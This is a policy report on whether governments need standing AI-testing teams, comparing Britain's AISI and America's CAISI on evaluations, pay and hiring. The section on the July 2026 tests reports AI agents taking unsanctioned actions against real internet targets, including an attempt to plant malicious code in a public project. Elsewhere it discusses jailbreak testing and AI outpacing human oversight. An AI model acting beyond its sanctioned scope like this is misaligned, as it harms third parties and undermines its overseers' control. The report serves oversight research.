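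The borrowed experts would search the system's logs for signs of tampering and investigate how an attacker could have interfered with its training. They would then look for the same fault in other infrastructure and design a way for people to override the system. Existing government teams would probably be too small for such a crisis. CAISI, which one of the paper's interviewees considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff at the time.

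The government already has several ways to bring in outsiders temporarily. The paper describes three as especially promising, but each has a serious gap.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | An outside organisation lends an employee and can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The government can appoint people from private companies | Appointees may not do work that regular staff already do |
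| Schedule A appointment | Appointees can do a wider range of work | Provides no way to share the cost of a salary |

Even these routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearance adds further delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get clearances, which excludes many of the country's AI experts. Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle, because an engineer might have to sell shares in an employer to do a few weeks of public service.

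The paper's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would come from companies, universities and non-profits, and would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would train together before any emergency. The other five proposals are more modest:

- Agencies would list the AI experts they already employ.
- They would add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep some outside experts on retainer.
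- Congress would create a new hiring power for emergencies, or let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.
- The government would speed up security clearances.
- Congress would pay for recruiters who understand the field.

O'Brien, Williams and their colleagues think that the reserve corps is the only proposal that might be enough by itself.

The best reply to their case is that somebody has to direct the experts who arrive, and much of the support for this comes from their own interviews. They found that people on short appointments can struggle as project managers and leaders, so agencies may need to train established staff for those jobs. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates. Specialists from different fields, such as AI and biology, need a shared technical language, which usually takes far longer to develop than a crisis lasts.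 The government therefore needs to already employ people who can choose the experts, brief them and translate between them, and a standing testing team is an obvious place to find such people.

Borrowing experts could also fail when the government most needs them. The paper acknowledges that companies may refuse to lend their experts in a crisis because the companies need them too. If the crisis involved a company's model, its employees would know the model best, and the government would be asking them to investigate their employer.

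The proposal also covers less than a testing body does. O'Brien, Williams and their colleagues address only crisis response, and they say research is urgently needed on how to get more government employees working on prevention. They doubt the government will permanently hire enough experts in the foreseeable future, partly because it has been cutting its workforce. A reserve corps would help with emergencies that a small team could not handle alone, but it is not designed to examine each new model before release.

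### Leaving the tests to independent firms

Governments could also rely on outside experts all year round by having independent organisations do the testing. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the institute supported certification schemes for such evaluators in July 2024. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, according to the Associated Press.

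The same report says the main weakness of the voluntary version is that developers can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* similarly says witnesses' evidence to British MPs showed that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. A firm paid by the developer may have more reason than a civil servant to avoid offending it, because the firm could lose income as well as access.

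Legislators have tried to solve this by making evaluators compulsory. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X that raises concerns about the results, describes the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would apply its strictest rules to developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the developer's safety plan, if followed, would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. California has already passed two laws, one creating a framework for verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

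A law can require a company to hire an evaluator without requiring it to follow the evaluator's advice. Transformer reports that an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have made developers hire a licensed auditor but let them ignore its recommendations. The amuse on X commentary warns that if only a few firms qualify for a licence, a new developer could run out of money while it waits for an assessment. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this risk by requiring a congressional watchdog to check each year whether there are enough evaluators and whether they are independent.

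Such a system would still need government experts. The Commerce Department would license the American evaluators, so its officials would need to be able to tell a rigorous evaluation from a poor one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set the requirements for British firms, and that the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. A government that outsourced its tests would need fewer testers, but they would have to be skilled enough to check the outside evaluators' work.

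### The questions that divide the views

Evidence from Britain, the United States and the European Union can help to decide between these views on five questions.

1. **What have governments used the teams for?** If officials mainly wanted the published numbers, the case for findings would be stronger. If they kept asking the staff about problems that no test had covered, that would favour the case for people. Advocates of law would want to know whether any company changed its plans against its will.

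2. **Can governments hire the people they need?** The case for borrowing assumes that they cannot hire enough of them, at least in the United States. A government might still be able to afford a permanent team of 100 even if it could never afford the hundreds of specialists that a large emergency might require.

3. **Do the staff stay?** If experienced testers leave before they have trained their replacements, Inspect and the published record may be most of what remains.

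4. **Does access last?** In October 2026, after AISI had regained access to the newest models, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan told reporters that a country reliant on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Repeated interruptions would strengthen the case for a legal right, provided that the right could bind a foreign company.

5. **Does any of it survive a change of government?** New ministers can cut a budget or stop publication without asking the legislature. Repealing a statute usually takes a vote, but a government that dislikes a law can also leave it unused. Software that other organisations have already copied is the hardest of these assets for a new government to take away.

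## How governments have used their testing teams

A standing team is more useful than its old reports when the work requires new testing or judgement, such as testing a new model, checking a repair or answering a minister's question. Such cases support valuing staff over past results only if the work made a difference and nobody else would have done it equally well. The British cases are much better documented than the American ones, but much of the public information about their effects comes from ministers and AISI, who both have reason to present the work favourably.

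### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies, so they could improve their cyber defences before models like it became common. AISI published its own findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared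 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

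No earlier report could have contained these results, but the team relied heavily on earlier work. AISI already had the ranges and had run the same tests on older models, so it could tell that Mythos was a large step up. An outside team that received the model in April without a range would have had to build one first. The six days may understate how long AISI had the model, because they count from the announcement and AISI may have had access before then.

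Ministers used the result almost at once. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister told British business leaders that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, get their companies certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. The head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times at about the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

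It is harder to show that the evaluation changed what the government did. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same ones that protect against traditional attacks. They also cited an OpenAI announcement from the night before. Without the evaluation, they could have written much the same letter based on Anthropic's own warnings. The larger measures they mentioned moved slowly. They promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly", but it was still unpublished almost eight months later, when 10 Downing Street announced that it would come out on 9 December. A bill to tighten cyber security rules for essential services was before Parliament in April and had still not passed at the start of December.

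The ministers also described one finding loosely. They wrote that, in AISI's assessment, the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months. AISI's account of the Mythos tests doesn't include that figure. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 by February, but that estimate covered only cyber capabilities. The ministers may have had a newer number from AISI's staff, but a business leader would still have thought that AISI had measured AI progress in general.

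Without AISI, the British government would have depended mainly on Anthropic's description of its own product, and some people thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence to settle the question only after Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.

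Other evaluators have some of the same skills. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves. It found a rate of progress on software tasks similar to the one AISI found on cyber tasks in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. An evaluator like METR could probably have run a useful test of Mythos if Anthropic had allowed it, and the public might then have learned much the same thing. But British ministers would still have lacked staff of their own who had seen the model and could answer questions about it in private.

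AISI's later tests are better evidence for keeping the team. In mid-May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Within about a month, anyone still relying on the April report would have wrongly believed that no model could complete Cooling Tower.

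The tests can go out of date just as quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it called its hardest cyber test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it, and that it "was solved the first time we used it". GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Zero Energy still had no human defenders, although AISI had said in April it planned simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. AISI now needs a harder test, but if a new one takes five months to build and models can already beat it when it is ready, even an experienced team may struggle to keep up.

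### Finding weaknesses and checking the repairs

After a developer tries to fix the weaknesses AISI reported, AISI's staff test the safeguards again. An old report is of little use for this, since a fix may block one version of an attack and leave others open. The tester has to know how the original attack worked and try variations on it.

In The Indian Express, Davies, who leads this work, said of the developers, "They actually strengthen their system with us." The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes broader claims, crediting the work with strengthening safeguards "in real systems" and helping companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions". Narayan, the AI minister, similarly described finding and fixing vulnerabilities before a model comes into wide use, but he named no release that a company had delayed or changed as a result.

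In September 2026, after reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. This is evidence that AISI was still working with OpenAI, but it does not show whether OpenAI changed anything after the tests.

The government's best figure is a roughly 40-fold increase, reported by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in the time AISI needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak from one generation of models to the next. Safeguards did improve on this measure, but the figure doesn't separate AISI's contribution from the other changes a company can make between generations. According to Transformer, AISI itself found that differences in how well safeguards held up usually depended on "how much company effort and resource" had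 gone into them. AISI's testers may well have influenced where companies directed that effort.

A more convincing comparison would measure one model's resistance to attack just before and just after the repair of a flaw that the company's own testers had missed. AISI may have such records, but publishing the details of a working attack could help people misuse a model.

Others would have found some of these flaws anyway. Companies test their own safeguards, and outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps. Academics in Italy, for instance, recently got a model to give them instructions related to bombs. But outsiders often have to wait until a model is on sale, and few of them have a government's knowledge of weapons. AISI has run studies in a real laboratory, and found that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus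 as those with only the internet. Few hobbyists or academics who break safeguards could check their results this way. AISI is therefore probably hardest to replace on biological and chemical weapons, and easier to replace on safeguards against more ordinary misuse.

### The tests of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, within days of OpenAI's agents attacking another company during a test. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained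 the incident within about an hour.

AISI described this as a routine evaluation, so the dates are no evidence that the team can respond quickly to events. During the test, AISI saw an agent target real people in this way for the first time. But these particular attacks would not have happened without the test. AISI had switched off some safeguards and given the agents open internet access, and Eastern Eye reports that it later accepted that it should have supervised them more closely. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed misbehaviour by their own models, so the public would probably have learned of the general problem without AISI. The clearest change in behaviour was at AISI itself, which tightened its controls, suspended further tests of Mythos and reported the incident to the NCSC and the data-protection regulator.

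### The letter to Andy Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about the possibility that AI systems could soon build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) answered a question that no test of a single model could settle. The government published it the next day.

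Burnham read their main conclusion to a committee of senior MPs. It was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they prefaced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, adds that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques could still prove adequate.

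Inc. Russia summarised the evidence behind the letter. The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher oversaw AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

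The directors thought that even partial automation could be dangerous. If AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A government that sees a model only shortly before its release could therefore learn about the most important developments late.

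They also gave reasons why progress might be slower. Companies could run short of computing power or new training data, and models might still need human help to interpret ambiguous results. Much of the data in the letter came from the developers' own estimates. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, governments would have little time to react, but the warning would also be hard to check in advance.

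Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
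- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, an offer that a government with only old test reports could not have made.

These decisions may have had causes other than the letter. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. In LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he praised Narayan for raising everyone's understanding of AI far above where it had been a few months earlier. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually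 do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

Officials can hardly have devised a Cabinet committee and a G20 programme in the day between the letter and the announcement. It seems more likely that Burnham had already decided to act, perhaps partly because of earlier conversations with AISI, which Downing Street's account also mentions, and that the letter gave him authoritative public reasons. He ordered an investigation of the DWP attack and a review of every department's cyber defences in response to the attack, and would presumably have done so without the letter.

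METR or a think tank could have written a similar summary, since so much of the letter's evidence came from the companies, but Burnham might have trusted it less. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote in September that the debate about AI ranged from "the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype'", and a prime minister who hears both needs advice from people with no product to sell. The letter is therefore the best British evidence for the premise that a government needs its own people to judge outside information. AISI's directors gathered the companies' figures, explained what they might mean and told Burnham how uncertain the conclusion was. The letter is much weaker evidence that AISI can verify what companies report about themselves.

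The prime minister could speak to the team's experts within days, but other parts of the state have found them harder to reach. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), whose MPs scrutinise AI policy, complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### American decisions and CAISI's unclear part in them

The American government has intervened more forcefully in what companies release, but it is unclear how much it relied on its testing team. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both until the department began easing the controls two weeks later. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export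 Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). CAISI's testers would be a natural choice to assess how serious a reported jailbreak is.

When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the risks. The bureau administers export controls and is a separate part of his department from CAISI. In another post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say who had done the analysis. CAISI's staff may have advised the bureau, or may have had no part in the decision.

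If the government's testers did advise it, this would be a stronger case than any of the British ones, because they would have helped decide within three weeks whether a major product could go back on sale. If they did not, the government restricted two of the world's most advanced models without consulting the specialists it employs to examine such models, and the team's expertise would have made no difference, however long its members had stayed.

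The settlement created more work for people with this kind of expertise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Somebody in government has to be able to judge whether those protocols are adequate and which reports matter.

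OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Both companies changed their plans under government pressure, and there is no public record of any AISI test having that effect. The pressure came from officials who could restrict exports or make requests that companies would find hard to refuse, and a government can do both without a testing team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to the government "picking the customers".

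## Pay and hiring

Government testing bodies compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Britain has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, at salaries that are high for the civil service but below what AI researchers usually earn. The United States has recruited far fewer, although most of the leading developers are American and CAISI's top salary is almost the same as AISI's. The difference in hiring seems to come mainly from the two bodies' budgets and from rules about who may apply.

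### AISI's growth

In June 2023 Hogarth found one AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state on AI policy. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had over 30 technical researchers, and by mid-2026 it had over 100 technical staff. On these figures, it gained a net total of roughly three people a month, both in its first year and in the two years after. Hogarth hinted at the effort this took when he left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

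The New York Times report carried by The Indian Express gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which seems to contradict the official count. The newspaper probably used the technical headcount for the entire staff. AISI lists its technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its whole workforce must be larger than 100. It also takes people on secondment from other employers, and a reporter might not count them as employees.

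Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in spring 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

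AISI has also given young researchers a lot of responsibility. Xander Davies, who was 25 when the New York Times met him, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Young researchers like him are probably easier for a government to recruit than established ones, who would have to give up more pay.

### How AISI pays above civil service scales

Central pay bands limit what British civil servants can earn at each grade. The Stack reported soon after AISI's launch that the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, while AISI was advertising jobs at £85,000 to £135,000. AISI could offer this much because it kept the base salary within the normal band and added a large allowance. Its Safeguard Analysis Lead, for example, would receive a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000.

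The AI Security Institute (AISI) still pays people this way. Its *Expression of Interest* for researchers who want to work on controlling future AI agents, which was on its job board in October 2026, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
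| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is 39 to 50 per cent of the total. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the most senior technical staff earn more only through the allowance. AISI places this role outside the government's usual pay framework for digital, data and technology specialists because the role requires deep expertise in advanced AI.

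The top of the advertised range has risen by only £10,000, or about 7 per cent, since AISI's early adverts. The bottom has fallen by £20,000, probably because AISI now also advertises jobs at more junior levels. The Safeguard Analysis Lead's minimum total pay was £105,000, the same as the Level 5 minimum today. If that job is now at Level 5, its base salary has risen by £6,910 and its minimum allowance has fallen by the same amount. In that case, civil service pay increases have left the job's minimum total pay unchanged while prices have risen.

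The higher base would still bring a larger pension. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. The contribution is about £17,900 a year at Level 5, compared with a little over £14,000 in the early advert. At Level 7 it is about £21,600, so the full package for the most senior technical staff is worth around £167,000. Senior leaders can earn more than the £145,000 maximum.

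### What CAISI can offer

CAISI had just over 20 staff in 2025, when O'Brien, Williams and their colleagues wrote their paper on surge capacity. In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If Transformer was using a figure of about 100 for AISI, CAISI had at most about 33.

CAISI's small team included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting models to behave as intended. Transformer wrote that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The American government can therefore attract excellent people, but it has not built a large team around them.

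CAISI's top salaries are about the same as AISI's, even though AISI is larger. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200. An advert for the agent security team, which the job site Fresh Gov Jobs reposted in February 2026, offered $121,785 to $197,200. AISI's maximum of £145,000 is worth about $195,000 at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. Higher top salaries therefore can't explain AISI's greater size, although the same salary may be more competitive in London than in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices.

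Both ends of CAISI's salary range rose by 1 per cent between the two adverts, which looks like a general federal pay rise. The maximum is probably the cap on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. If so, it is unrelated to what an AI researcher could earn elsewhere. CAISI's parent agency has its own pay-for-performance system, which gives managers more freedom to reward good work but does not seem to let them advertise salaries above the usual maximum.

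According to NIST, the agency advertised the agent security jobs under direct-hire authority, which is for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Officials do not have to rate and rank the applicants or give preference to military veterans. They send everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager. This shortens the process but does not raise the salary.

The terms of the job could also put people off. New employees may have to serve a one-year trial period and then lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own needs as well as the person's performance, so someone could do good work and still have to leave. The appointment can last up to four years without a new hiring competition. A researcher who left a permanent position at a company would have much less security and lower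 pay.

CAISI had stopped recruiting by the end of September 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's latest name, described six teams and said none was hiring. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had said CAISI would bring in a wide range of experts over the coming months, as federal employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profits. The notices may be temporary, since NIST last updated the careers page on the final day of the federal financial year. But CAISI also had no permanent leader that autumn, which could make it harder to plan new posts. People could still apply to join one team through a research associateship programme at the National Academies, which takes applications twice a year.

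The AI Security Institute was still recruiting in October 2026, though not on a large scale. Its job board had eight listings, all in London. Four were for particular jobs, including an engineering lead and a senior software engineer for its chemical and biological work. The other four invited people to express interest in case a suitable job came up.

### How much more the companies pay

Many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to the New York Times report. A $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's top salary if it covered one year. If it covered four years, it would be worth $500,000 a year, about two and a half times the top salary. Either gap is far too large for a slightly higher allowance to close.

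Such packages usually combine a salary with equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them. The government could at least try to match a salary, which is a known amount, but a civil service job cannot offer a stake in a company that might multiply in value. The Stack cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million, so the pay gap existed well before ChatGPT, when far fewer companies were competing for the same people.

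Ian Hogarth's experience shows how much equity can be worth. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government, to avoid a conflict of interest. He said that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all", because he had a mortgage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. Early investors would have gained less, because a growing company issues new shares, which reduces the portion of the company that each old share represents. Even if this halved the gain, a stake worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth more than $1.1 million at that valuation.

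Anthropic is unlikely to grow as much again. Another 225-fold increase would make it worth about $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. New employees may still receive very valuable shares, but someone who joins a government instead today gives up less potential growth than Hogarth did in 2023.

Equity also makes it harder for people to move into government. LawAI's paper on surge capacity lists stock options, restricted stock units and profit participation units among the holdings that can create conflicts of interest for American officials. The people with the most relevant experience are likely to have such holdings, because they have worked for the developers that CAISI tests. CAISI's new staff must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and again every year. Restrictions that apply after they leave government may also limit their next job.

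### What the budgets could pay for

AISI has a budget of £66 million a year. If 100 people each earned £135,000, the top of the early advertised range, their salaries would cost £13.5 million, or about a fifth of the budget. At the current maximum of £145,000, they would cost £14.5 million, and pension contributions would bring the total to about £16.7 million, or a quarter of the budget. The actual cost of 100 technical staff is lower because most earn less than the maximum.

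AISI could therefore afford to pay its technical staff more, but the pay rules seem to prevent it. It has other costs, such as its non-technical teams and grants for outside researchers. But it has priority access to the government's computing programme, worth over £1.5 billion, so it may not have to buy all its computing power from its own budget. Doubling the pay of 100 people on the maximum salary would cost another £14.5 million, which would strain AISI's budget but be possible.

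Matching the companies' pay would cost far more than doubling everyone's salary. A package of $2 million a year is about £1.5 million, so 100 of them would cost roughly £150 million, more than twice AISI's budget. The money needed to double salaries would cover about ten such packages. That might secure a few rare experts, but their colleagues would be doing similar work for a tenth of the pay.

The same calculation gives a very different result for CAISI, whose regular funding is $10 million a year. Employing 100 people on the maximum salary of $197,200 would cost $19.7 million in salaries alone. Even 22 people on that salary would take up 43 per cent of the budget, before benefits, computing or travel. CAISI therefore can't afford many researchers at the maximum salary, and it can't pay any of them more.

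The next table shows how this would change with more money. It counts only salaries, so the real numbers of staff would be lower.

| CAISI's funding for a year | Staff it could pay $197,200 if it bought nothing else | Share of funding needed for 100 of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million, its regular funding | 50 | 197% |
| $15 million, including a loan | 76 | 131% |
| $20 million, in the House bill | 101 | 99% |
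| $84 million, IFP's recommendation | 425 | 23% |
| $100 million, its sponsor's estimate of the need | 507 | 20% |

CAISI's $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund is spread over two years. Transformer counts the loan when it reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. A two-year loan can pay for equipment or a short project, but it is a poor basis for offering a job that might last four years.

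Officials and legislators agree that CAISI needs more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* covers a July 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official. Kratsios said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted CAISI to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty". Jay Obernolte, the congressman who sponsored the bill to establish CAISI in law, said it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million in his bill.

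More money would let CAISI hire more people and give them better equipment, but it would not raise the maximum salary unless the government also changed the pay rules. With $100 million, CAISI would be in much the same position as AISI, able to pay a team of 100 with a fifth of its budget but unable to offer any of them as much as a developer could.

Britain has kept about 100 specialists without paying competitive salaries. This partly answers the case for relying on borrowed experts, even if no government could keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries.

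### Citizenship, vetting and procedure

CAISI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person. AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality (Davies, for example, is American), which would give it a much larger pool of candidates. In May 2024 AISI also announced an office in San Francisco to recruit there, and agreed with its Canadian counterpart to allow secondments between them.

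AISI's basic vetting is also fairly light. New staff need a criminal record check and a baseline security check before they start. AISI strongly prefers people eligible for a further counter-terrorism check, and some jobs require a higher clearance. A foreign researcher may therefore be able to start most of the technical work but not the most secret projects.

American drug rules may exclude more candidates. The job CAISI advertised requires a drug test, and LawAI warns in a paper that security clearance standards could exclude or discourage people who have used drugs, especially in Silicon Valley. CAISI opened an office in downtown San Francisco to be near the industry's workers, but these rules may deter some of them from applying.

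The American application process was also designed for different jobs. CAISI's research scientists are officially "IT specialists", and applicants must show experience in four areas, including customer service. Officials read only the first two pages of a résumé. Academic qualifications don't count towards the requirements, so someone with a doctorate in machine learning must show that their research gave them the right experience. A strong candidate can meet these conditions, but a researcher with offers from several companies may not bother to apply.

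Direct-hire authority removes some of the delay but probably not all, since other fast routes into the American government still take months. LawAI's paper also warned that agencies cannot see one another's recruitment as it happens, so in a crisis they could compete for the same few experts.

AISI tries to find some people before it has a job for them. Its *Expression of Interest* is for researchers whose ideas do not fit its current work but might help it understand misbehaviour by AI agents more than a year from now. Its recruiters contact them if a suitable job comes up. The argument for lasting expertise depends on AISI adapting when models change, and this approach should help it do so. It could also save time in an emergency, although a list of interested people is much less useful than a group that has already passed security checks.

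### Why people accept lower pay

AISI tries to attract researchers by advertising early access to models from several developers, plenty of computing power and direct influence over how governments handle AI. Staff can publish their work and choose research projects without having to help sell a product. They also get five days a year and an allowance for learning, and AISI promises that talented people will "own important problems early".

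The few public statements from staff are mostly consistent with this. Those who called their job a "tour of duty" presumably meant a period of public service, and Hogarth said he joined because he believed "the government has a role to play" in getting AI right. But people who accepted the lower salary are bound to sound less concerned about money than those who turned it down. Their statements show that a sense of purpose is enough for some good researchers, though we can't tell from them how many others the salary put off.

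Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant who spoke to The Stack when AISI was starting to hire, thought it could realistically attract people from private companies. She said more of her candidates wanted to use their skills to help others. She also mentioned that a security clearance makes someone more valuable to later employers, so a few years in government can lead to a higher salary. This helps a testing body recruit people but not keep them.

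O'Shea also thought that some specialists might avoid government work because they would not always have the latest technology. AISI, however, lets its staff use models before their release, which gives it a hiring advantage, at least over universities and non-profits. It is less of an advantage over the developers, whose researchers can work with a model even earlier and learn how the company trained it.

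AISI also cannot promise early access to models by itself. If developers stopped giving AISI their new models, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly considered doing in September 2026, its jobs would become less attractive at the same salaries. AISI could then find it harder to replace people who leave, while its existing staff would have less to test.

CAISI has a similar problem with publication. Its December 2025 advertisement for a research scientist listed research papers among the team's work, but since June 2026 it has not been allowed to publish its assessments of models. Researchers often rely on published work to get their next job, so those who accept a lower salary at CAISI may now also leave with fewer publications.

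## Staff turnover and what leaves with the staff

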